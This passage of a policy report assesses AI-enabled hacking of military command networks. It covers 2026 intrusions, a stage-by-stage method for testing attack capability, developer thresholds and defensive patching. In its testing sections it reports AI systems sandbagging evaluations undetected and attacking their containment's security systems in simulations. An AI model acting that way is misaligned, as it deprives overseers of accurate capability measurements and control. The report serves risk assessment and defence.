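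A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice such a campaign and close the hackers' accounts. Hackers are harder to detect and stop when they use a tool that anyone can copy. Artex, for example, which a Chinese engineer released in July 2026, was meant to help organisations test their own defences. Hackers adapted it for real attacks, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), first published in the New York Times.

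On 13 November, the FBI warned about Artex, a tool that uses a language model to automate several stages of an intrusion. According to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026), the FBI said hackers had been misusing Artex since at least August and, in some cases, had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours. The FBI also warned that the tool could let people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that Artex "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques".

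The engineer removed the original version in October, but copies and a commercial edition were still available. This supports the earlier argument that hacking skill spreads easily once someone has put it into software. Most of the known victims were businesses, and the FBI's examples include South Korean financial institutions and a backup service with many customers. These attacks are not a good guide to how the tool would do against a classified network.

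#### The spy agencies' open-source system

On 24 November, the New York Times reported that hackers had got into a system shared by the CIA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Analysts used the system to study public and commercially available information. People familiar with the matter believed the hackers had used Artex. They said the breach had exposed unclassified information but had not put classified material at risk.

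This is some of the best public evidence of an AI-assisted intrusion into a sensitive American government system. On the scale of outcomes, the hackers appear to have got as far as reading data, although investigators had not said exactly what information they obtained, if any. Even unclassified research could be valuable to a foreign government. Analysts' searches might show which countries or military developments they were watching or overlooking.

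WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026), summarising Washington Post coverage, notes that the system was also easier to reach than a closed network because analysts who study public information need access to outside websites. The breach therefore fits the pattern in public tests, where AI does best against networks it can reach, but provides little evidence about closed ones.

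Investigators had not identified the hackers, but some of the people who spoke to the Times thought the use of Artex pointed to China. That seems like a weak clue by itself, because the tool had been public since July and hackers anywhere could have copied it. Western officials say Chinese intelligence services have a long record of attacking American agencies, which Beijing denies.

#### Other intrusions reported in November

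Hackers had also recently used Artex in an intrusion aimed at the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, according to International Business Times UK, which cited Nextgov's reporting. This is the clearest public report of hackers using AI against a US military organisation. But one source called the incident low-impact, and the report doesn't say what the hackers reached. Even breaking into the unit's office computers would not have given them control of the networks it defends.

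Google reported that intruders used an AI hacking tool in the US aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). The article also says that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Aerospace companies often supply armed forces, but it is not public whether the intruders obtained any weapon designs.

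The European Commission also said it had come under an AI-assisted attack in October, according to *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that attackers used AI in recent breaches of Canadian and American systems. Neither report shows that an AI has got into a foreign military command network.

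Investigators can find it hard to tell how much an AI contributed to an attack. Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications and information agency, said it was difficult to distinguish conclusively between attacks carried out by people and those that use AI agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* (2026). He did not say how many AI-assisted attacks NATO had seen. According to DiMolfetta's *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (2026), Amazon executives say that attackers using AI hacking tools can blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces. Traces of Artex, one of these tools, might show that hackers used it, but a skilled team could have used it for one small step and done the rest by hand.

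Some attacks that look human probably involved AI, while journalists and officials may be too quick to assume AI was involved in any intrusion that happens during a wave of alarming news. Network failures can also have causes other than an attack. An NSA classified network went down for days in November, and officials said that hackers had not caused it.

### The Cloud One breach

The breach closest to military command and control was in Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Reuters first reported it on 27 November. The platform runs scores of applications for pay, logistics, maintenance and other work, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship Cloud One platform*, the Times of Israel article that carries the Reuters report. One application, Cloud-Based Command and Control, combines air defence radar and other data from across North America. Another tracks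 bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations worldwide.

One source told Reuters that the hackers had reached the part of the platform used to administer it. In theory, this might have let them track spare parts or check whether aircraft were ready to fly. But it was unclear whether they had done so, and Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they had stolen anything. No source said that the hackers had altered radar data or interfered with the command and control application.

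The response to a breach can weaken a force's security even if the intruders do nothing more after getting in. In this case, according to Reuters' sources, the Air Force paused the transfer of more applications to Cloud One, and personnel could not update the ones already running there, so they could not install fixes while technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

The Associated Press soon published a more reassuring account, which Business Standard ran as *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe*. A person familiar with the incident called it a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical system. The Pentagon told AFP that its systems were "safe, secure", but did not specifically deny the breach.

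Both accounts could be accurate if the hackers gained powerful access without using it, or if the most important applications had separate protection. Reuters had more sources, but they seem to have known more about the access than about its consequences. The Associated Press relied on one person, who may have wanted to calm concerns. Until the Air Force publishes more, the breach is evidence that hackers could get into a platform that hosts a command and control application, but not that they got into the application itself.

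No one has established that AI played a role in the Cloud One breach. Fakti.bg's *Hackers breached the U.S. Air Force cloud system* says so explicitly, and the Reuters and Associated Press reports mention AI only as background. The Associated Press's source said the hackers got in early in 2026, but the AI tool Artex did not become public until July. If the source is right, the hackers could not have used the public version of Artex for the original break-in, although they could have used another AI tool or none.

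## How would one assess an AI's ability against command and control in particular?

No public test measures whether an AI system could hack a military command network. An assessor has to divide a particular attack into stages, find out how well AI does at each, and run new tests for the stages nobody has studied. Intelligence agencies could do all this in secret, and may already have done so. Outsiders can do only part of it, but that part shows which published scores matter most for command systems.

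### One attacker, one target, one outcome

The assessment depends on the attacker, the target and the intended effect, so assessors should settle all three before running any tests. In a hypothetical case, a state wants to protect a missile launcher by making it appear ten kilometres away on the screens of an enemy operations centre. The state has its own copy of a leading model without safeguards, plenty of computing power and some stolen documents, but no spy inside the centre. The centre's computers are on a closed network.

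The answer could be very different for another attacker or target. A criminal group with a rented model would probably fail against the same centre, while the same state might fairly easily read supply records on an office network.

Assessors also have to define success. A test that stops once the AI has entered the network measures whether it can break in, but not whether it can falsify information such as a launcher's position on the screen. The accounts of the Mythos test on classified American systems are hard to compare because nobody has said publicly what counted as success.

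### Evidence for each stage

The invented attack has roughly eight stages:

| Stage | Public evidence about AI |
|---|---|
| Learn which software the centre uses | Very little |
| Break into a supplier's office network | Simulated company networks and some real intrusions |
| Find an unknown flaw in the software | Strong for commercial software |
| Turn the flaw into a working exploit | Strong for commercial software |
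| Get the exploit into the closed network | Almost none |
| Reach the machine that handles the ship's reports | Simulated company networks |
| Change the launcher's position without causing an obvious fault | Weak, mostly from one simulated industrial system |
| Have the operators believe the new position | None |

Some of the best evidence on finding and exploiting flaws comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. It gave Astra source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no suggestions for how to do it. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary account, it took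 control of the operating system within 12 hours.

An attacker may not have the source code of military software. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs, including network protocols and firmware (software built into equipment), so the programs should not have appeared in the model's training data. Astra solved 99.2% within four tries and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. This adds to the evidence that keeping source code secret gives little protection once an attacker has a copy of the program.

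Another of OpenAI's tests is slightly more like getting through the barrier around a closed network. It includes three programs of the kind that control what data may leave an isolated system, and Astra defeated one of them. But Astra could already reach those programs, and a remote attacker can't reach a system behind an air gap.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security, because the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. Their account of the Hugging Face attack does not fit this well, because OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown vulnerability during the attack. The argument still seems reasonable for closed networks, where no public case contradicts it.

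### Testing the missing stages

Testers could build a replica of the operations centre to assess the stages without evidence. It would need the same software versions as the real centre and, where possible, spare or retired military hardware, in a building with no outside connection. Simulated ships could send it realistic reports.

A replica can be easier or harder to attack than the real system, for example if it leaves out an old machine that everyone has forgotten. To check for this, a human red team could attack both. If the team finds very different weaknesses in the two, the AI's results on the replica would be a poor guide to how it would perform against the real system.

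Testers should also vary what they tell the AI. They could give it only public documents in some runs, design documents of the kind a spy might steal in others, and full source code and network plans in the rest. If the AI succeeds only with the source code and network plans, the danger depends mainly on whether the attacker's spies can get them.

Getting into the closed network is the hardest stage to test because it may depend on a person carrying something inside. An AI's score on a replica does not measure how often people would do that. Armed forces can learn more from authorised exercises that check whether their own staff and suppliers follow the rules for moving data.

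Experienced operators could test the final stage by working ordinary shifts on the replica, while the testers move the launcher during some of them. The testers would measure how often the operators notice, or ask the ship to confirm the position before anyone fires.

### Defenders on duty

Liu and colleagues argue that testers need to see an AI carry out a whole attack and adapt to the defenders' countermeasures. For a command network, the defenders should include people who work normal shifts and don't know which shifts will include an attack, because a team that expects an intruder will be unusually alert. Testers should also count false alarms, since a real team might start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

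Showing that an AI's attack is very unlikely to succeed would take many runs. If an AI fails in all of n independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 failures in a row. If each run took 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, people would have to defend the network for about 4,600 hours. Testers would probably have to use automated defenders for most runs and people for a few.

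Published claims about the hardest targets rest on far fewer attempts. Irregular's elite level, where Astra solved nothing, contained only seven challenges, according to OpenAI. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate there is 0% to 35%. In November, OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which failed all 15 of the hardest challenges in a larger set, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. That narrows the interval to 0% to 20%, but the calculation treats the challenges as a random sample of such targets, which they are not.

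### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI has a 5% chance of getting its exploit into the closed network and an 80% chance at each of the other seven stages. Each figure is the chance of passing that stage for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. An attempt succeeds only if the AI passes every stage, so the chance is

0.8⁷ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0105,

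or about 1%.

A 1.05% chance of success per attempt is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI can try again. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.0105)¹⁰⁰, or about 65%.

Now suppose that after each failure there is a 20% chance that the defenders catch the attacker and stop the whole campaign. The attacker gets another attempt only after failing and escaping notice, which has a probability of about 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.79. The total chance of success, however many attempts the attacker plans, is then

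0.0105 / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. The attacker would make fewer than five attempts on average. A fairly modest chance of detection has cut the danger from 65% to 5%, so a test without defenders could be badly misleading.

Whether the attempts are independent matters just as much. If the 5% figure means that one network in 20 has a usable way in and the other 19 have none, repeated attempts on the same network can't raise the chance of success above 5%, even with a thousand attempts and no defenders. Failures tend to repeat because each attempt uses the same model, with the same weaknesses, against the same network.

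Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed. An AI that has already found a flaw and written an exploit doesn't have to start again, and it may learn from its failures. In the example, an AI that has passed the first four stages has about a 2.6% chance of completing the remaining four each time it repeats them.

The hardest stage limits the total more than any other:

| Change to the example | Chance per attempt |
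|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| AI becomes perfect at finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through the network | 2% |
| AI becomes perfect at all seven easier stages | 5% |
| Chance of getting into the closed network rises to 80% | 17% |

Public tests mostly measure the three abilities in the second row. A model could improve greatly on those tests and still only double its chance of success against a command and control system. Help from a bribed technician could multiply that chance by 16.

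With this method, an assessor can make almost any attack look impossible by dividing it into more stages. If we split each of the seven easier stages into two and gave every half an 80% chance of success, the total would fall to about 0.2%, although the attack would be no harder. The calculation also covers only one route, while a real attacker would look for the easiest of several. Assessors should therefore ask experts to estimate separately the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and investigate any large difference between the two estimates.

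### Reporting the uncertainty

The assessment should report a range. If the chance of getting into the closed network is between 0.5% and 20%, the chance of success per attempt is between about 0.1% and 4%. With the same defenders, the total chance across attempts is between about 0.5% and 18%. More tests of exploit writing would hardly narrow this range, so the next test should measure how likely the AI is to get into the closed network.

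A low score also needs scrutiny, because the AI may have refused a task or deliberately done badly. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests either overcoming such behaviour or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. In its biology tests, OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a success, and testers using a command network could do the same.

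### The thresholds that companies use

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government says will trigger added safeguards. OpenAI has two for hacking, one of which it calls High. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

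A model reaches the Critical level if, without human guidance, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development.

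A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. A state with skilled hackers might benefit from such a model long before it reached the High threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released Astra two days later with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November, and OpenAI offered it only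 to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The 2025 framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. In practice, the threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and strengthen its safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

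The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a level for hacking based on whether a model's help with high-impact attacks would add severe harm. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep studying but had no formal hacking threshold. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports.

### Would a threshold register a military ability?

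OpenAI's framework lists "hacking military or industrial systems" among the harms that a Critical model could cause. But the tests behind Astra's rating used browsers, operating systems, phones, databases and simulated networks. The rating therefore shows great general hacking skill, though it is weak evidence that Astra could hack a particular command network.

A model trained on a replica of one country's air-defence network might be very good at attacking that network but mediocre at most other hacking. It might meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, since it could carry out a whole attack on a hardened target, but OpenAI's tests would miss it because none of them includes such a network. Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have the same difficulty, since neither can judge the harm from an ability it has no way to test.

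This gap may not matter much for general-purpose models. A model that could defeat a command network would probably also be very good at attacking ordinary software, and so would cross a general threshold first. The gap matters more for a specialised model that a government builds in secret, because no company's threshold would apply to it.

A separate threshold for command systems would be hard to set up. OpenAI formally tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, including that it is measurable. OpenAI also studies whether models could help someone build or obtain a nuclear threat undetected, which is different from interfering with nuclear warnings or orders. It plans to consult the US government on that research because some of the information is classified. A similar arrangement would make sense for command systems.

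### Who could run the tests

No single organisation has everything it would need, at least as far as the public can tell:

| Tester | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Full access to their models, and the computing power to test them at length | Military systems to test on, and independence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Experience with simulated networks and a record of publishing results | Any public range based on a command network |
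| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Experience testing American and foreign models | Any published test on a command network |
| NSA | Access to classified networks and knowledge of foreign ones | Public accountability for its results |
| Military red teams | Permission to attack real systems while crews use them | Enough staff and facilities, and perhaps the newest models |

Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has described models such as Mythos as "cyber weapons" and says their developers must be careful with them. Developers should be careful, but they cannot judge the danger to networks they aren't allowed to see. A good test would probably need a developer to supply the model with its refusals removed, an agency to run it inside a classified building,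 and a red team to compare the model's work with their own. The Mythos test may have worked like this. KIRO 7 reports that it took place through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with outside partners.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. More public testing would reduce developers' power to judge their own products, but it would produce independent evidence about command systems only if the institutions also had access to realistic replicas of those systems.

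### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI hacking ability. Under the order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Under the order, developers can volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government access before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government may therefore see a model well before the public does, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

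Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but probably not to build a replica of an operations centre and train people to defend it. The order does not require tests on military networks, although the NSA is well placed to include them.

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, and the public does not know what the government tested or found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

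Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, even when cooperation is called voluntary. Ten days after the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days. She suspects that AI companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

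The vetting would also be limited to the best American models, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A foreign government would have no reason to submit a model it had built for its own hackers. A check before release also cannot prevent an accident during a developer's own tests, which is how the Hugging Face attack began.

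### Secrecy and outside checks

The results are the strongest case for secrecy. An enemy could use a list of the stages at which an AI succeeded against a real command network to decide where to attack. Semafor adds that an early look at new models could help the government with its own offensive hacking, which it would want to keep private. The article also argues that there may be little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

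However, secrecy would keep outsiders from finding out if the NSA used a poor replica, stopped after too few runs or gave the AI too little information. The agency also has mixed interests, since it uses AI to look for flaws in foreign networks as well as to protect American ones. In its summary of *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists warns more broadly against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

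De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds and keeping the tests classified. Export controls already work this way. For decades, the US government published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that required a licence, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review.

Developers would know from a published threshold when to expect a review, but the threshold would not show whether the reviewers had done their job. Outsiders with security clearances could check that by examining the replica, the number of runs and the definition of success. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could then publish a summary. In a similar report in 2018, GAO described how red teams had broken into weapons but did not name the weapons. A summary of AI tests could state the furthest outcome reached, whether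 defenders were on duty and how uncertain the result was, without revealing any flaws.

### When the test creates the danger

A good test of this kind could produce what an attacker needs, because its logs might contain working exploits for the command network and a record of which approaches failed. When OpenAI found flaws in the browser and operating system, it told the companies or developers responsible and withheld the products' names. Military systems can take far longer to fix, so the results might stay dangerous for years.

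The replica itself may be even more valuable. A developer can train a model on any task that a program can score, and attacking an automated replica of a command network is such a task. Anyone who stole the replica could let an AI practise on it thousands of times, and the shortage of practice material would no longer protect the real network.

Testers can limit this danger by splitting the work. One team could test the flaw-finding stage on a few programs, and another could test the operators with false reports that a person typed in, so that no single set of files contained a complete attack. They could also delete the AI's working notes after extracting the results, and keep the tested copy of the model away from any later training. Testers who split the work might miss problems that appear only when an AI carries out the whole attack.

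Assessors also have to contain the AI during the test. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated. OpenAI described a later simulation based on that incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a September update to its system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A replica of a command network should therefore have no connection to the real one, even if the model has behaved perfectly in every earlier test.

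## Can defenders using AI fix the weaknesses first?

An AI that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner. The owner has the advantages of holding the source code, testing without hiding, and being able to repair a flaw for everyone who installs the fix. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Firefox maker Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days.

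Source code is probably the least important of these advantages, since the newest models are very good at working out what a program does without it. Not having to hide should help defenders more, because stealth seems to be one of AI hackers' weaker skills. The third advantage depends on owners making repairs, and in 2026 owners fell far behind on them.

### When more searching helps the defender

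*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a simple model of attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In the model, increasing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first, but favours the defender once both invest enough.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance p of finding any one of them. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. On average, that leaves

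100 × p × (1 − p)

usable flaws. When p is small, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker new ones to use. When p is large, the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

Now suppose the defender repairs only a share r of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The attacker then has 100 × p × (1 − rp) usable flaws:

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs a quarter |
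|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |
| 99% | 1 | 74 |

In this version, better searching by both sides eventually helps the defender only if r is above one half. Below that, each improvement in AI gives the attacker more usable flaws. Even the best case in the table is not very safe, because an average of one usable flaw means about a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one, and one may be enough.

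Real software differs from the example in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so there are always more to find. But an owner can search a program before releasing it, when no attacker has a copy. If both sides use similar AI models, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they repair those flaws quickly but hurts them otherwise.

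### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, the largest public attempt to give defenders a head start. The project gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before models with similar skills became widely available. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

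Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and communications.

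Repairs are easiest to follow in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by an AI model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
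| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be mistaken. In May, the share was 14% (75 of 530), but that figure covered only the more serious flaws. A repair protects users only after they install it, and the dashboard doesn't show how many have.

In May, Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because maintainers by convention get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. The share repaired by November may be low partly because many reports were new. Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws listed only about 2,300 as reported in early September, so more than half of the reports counted in November may have been less than 90 days old. But even if all 629 repairs were for those 2,300 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only about 27% of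 them.

People are the main constraint, because someone has to check that a suspected flaw is real, write a report, design a repair and make sure the repair doesn't break anything else. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can move faster on code they own. Customers of an Anthropic security product repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

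#### How good are the findings?

Some outsiders think Anthropic has oversold Project Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs in Anthropic's ledger, just 15 more than in September. That count probably understates progress, because the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 repairs to 629 over roughly the same period. But the mismatch makes Anthropic's figures harder to trust. Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the company was withholding details and in effect asking people to take its word.

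The severity ratings also look too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

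VulnCheck knows of attackers using only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or defenders may have found them first. The low count is weak evidence about states, which would try to keep such attacks secret. The criticisms are good reason to discount the number of flaws found, but the slow repairs are still just as worrying, because maintainers who spend time rejecting mistaken reports have less time to fix real flaws.

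### The experts' letter

If defenders have to fix weaknesses before attackers find them, it matters who can use the best models. In the June 2026 letter, more than 100 security experts and company leaders, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, opposed the government's order to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. The letter did not object to Anthropic's own decision to limit access to Mythos.

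KIRO 7 reports that the letter called it dangerous to remove the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing. Many of the signatories regularly used other models for security work. If Mythos was "not uniquely good", as they said, the order would have done little to stop a foreign attacker, who could use a different model. But defenders could then have switched too, so losing Mythos for a few weeks would have hurt them less than the letter implied.

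The letter is more persuasive about the longer term. Restricting one company's model gains little time if several others can do the same work, and that time is useful only if defenders use it to make repairs.

### When a repair breaks something

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted nearly all departing flights for about five hours. Two weeks later, Business Standard carried a news-agency report that, according to officials, a likely cause was patches (software fixes) the FAA had made in response to flaws found by AI. Named officials and the contractor have given a different explanation, so the outage is not clear evidence that fast repair can cause major disruption.

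The day after the stoppage, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was no evidence of any AI-related issue (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). On 30 November, the contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that the routers flooded the network with messages and the disruption affected 1.5 million passengers over three days. L3Harris has an interest in blaming the equipment, and the manufacturer says its device worked as configured. But neither company mentioned an AI-prompted patch, so the earlier claim now looks doubtful.

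A better example is the failure of an internal NSA communications system that month. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) calls it the only recent outage that anyone has explicitly and publicly tied to AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency had been installing patches for a vulnerability that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. If a rushed patch can disable a system at one of the government's most technically skilled agencies, a commander might reasonably hesitate to install one during a war. An enemy could even benefit from publishing a batch of real flaws just before an attack, because defenders might disrupt their own networks while rushing to patch them.

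### Why weapons are a hard case

The NSA has used Mythos to look for flaws in the Pentagon's systems, so armed forces can benefit from faster searching too, but fixing the flaws is harder. Travis Veillon, a civilian employee of the US Army Corps of Engineers, argues in *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI will find flaws in military networks faster than people can test and install repairs. He gives no data on how long military repairs take, but GAO's 2018 audit found that fully testing one fix for a weapon could take months.

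In an example with invented timings, an AI finds a flaw in an open-source component of the computer that displays radar reports on a ship. The component's maintainers release a repair after two weeks. The contractor that built the display takes three months to add the repaired component. Military engineers spend another three months checking that the change doesn't delay or corrupt radar reports and certifying the system again. The ship returns to port four months later, and technicians install the new version. The whole process takes about ten and a half months, and an AI that could write the first repair instantly would shorten it by only two weeks.

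Such delays are more dangerous because flaws are usually made public about 45 days after a fix becomes available, according to Anthropic. In the example, attackers could read about the flaw more than eight months before the ship was safe from it. The wait may get shorter for serious flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for them from January 2027. That may push makers of ordinary software to act faster, but it could expose anyone who needs longer.

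Another obstacle is that the Department of Defense often buys a weapon without the right to see or change all of its software. An AI might find flaws in the finished program without the source code, but the department would still need the contractor to repair them properly. If the contract doesn't cover such repairs, the two sides first have to agree on who pays. A weapon may also outlast the company that wrote part of its software, or the careers of the people who understood it.

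AI could speed up some of the later steps. A model could write tests for a new version and run them on a simulated ship, or translate old code into languages that prevent common memory errors. Officials would then have to decide how far to trust tests written by an AI. AI also can't shorten the wait for a ship to return to port. In the meantime, isolation gives the ship's computers some protection, because an attacker who knows about the flaw still has to reach them.

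### Designs that survive unknown flaws

Since some flaws will remain, engineers can also try to limit the harm those flaws can cause. The best-known military experiment is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that began in 2012. Its researchers used formal verification, in which they wrote an exact mathematical description of what a piece of software is allowed to do and then proved that the code never does anything else. A computer checks each step of the proof. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries only some of the possible inputs, the proof covers all of them.

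One of the programme's test vehicles was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Researchers rebuilt critical parts of its software around seL4, a small, verified operating-system core that keeps programs separate from one another. In 2015, a red team started with access to a less important part of the helicopter's computer and failed to break into the rest in six weeks.

This result is impressive because the team had a head start that few real attackers would get. Verification removes whole classes of flaws at once, so defenders don't have to find each flaw before attackers do. However, the attackers were people working in 2015, and no one seems to have publicly repeated the test with a current AI.

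A proof also has limits that don't depend on the attacker's skill. It covers only the properties the researchers wrote down, and it usually assumes that the hardware works as described. Verified software would still display a false radar report if the report came from a source the software was designed to accept.

Verification is rare because it takes so much work. The first proof of seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and a modern fighter runs on millions of lines. AI might help more with verification than with repairing old weapons. A computer can check a proof automatically, so developers can train models to write proofs by the same trial and error that teaches them to hack. People would still have to decide what the software should do. Verification would probably be more practical for new weapons than for old ones, and for a small component that keeps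 programs separate than for an entire aircraft.

#### Zero trust

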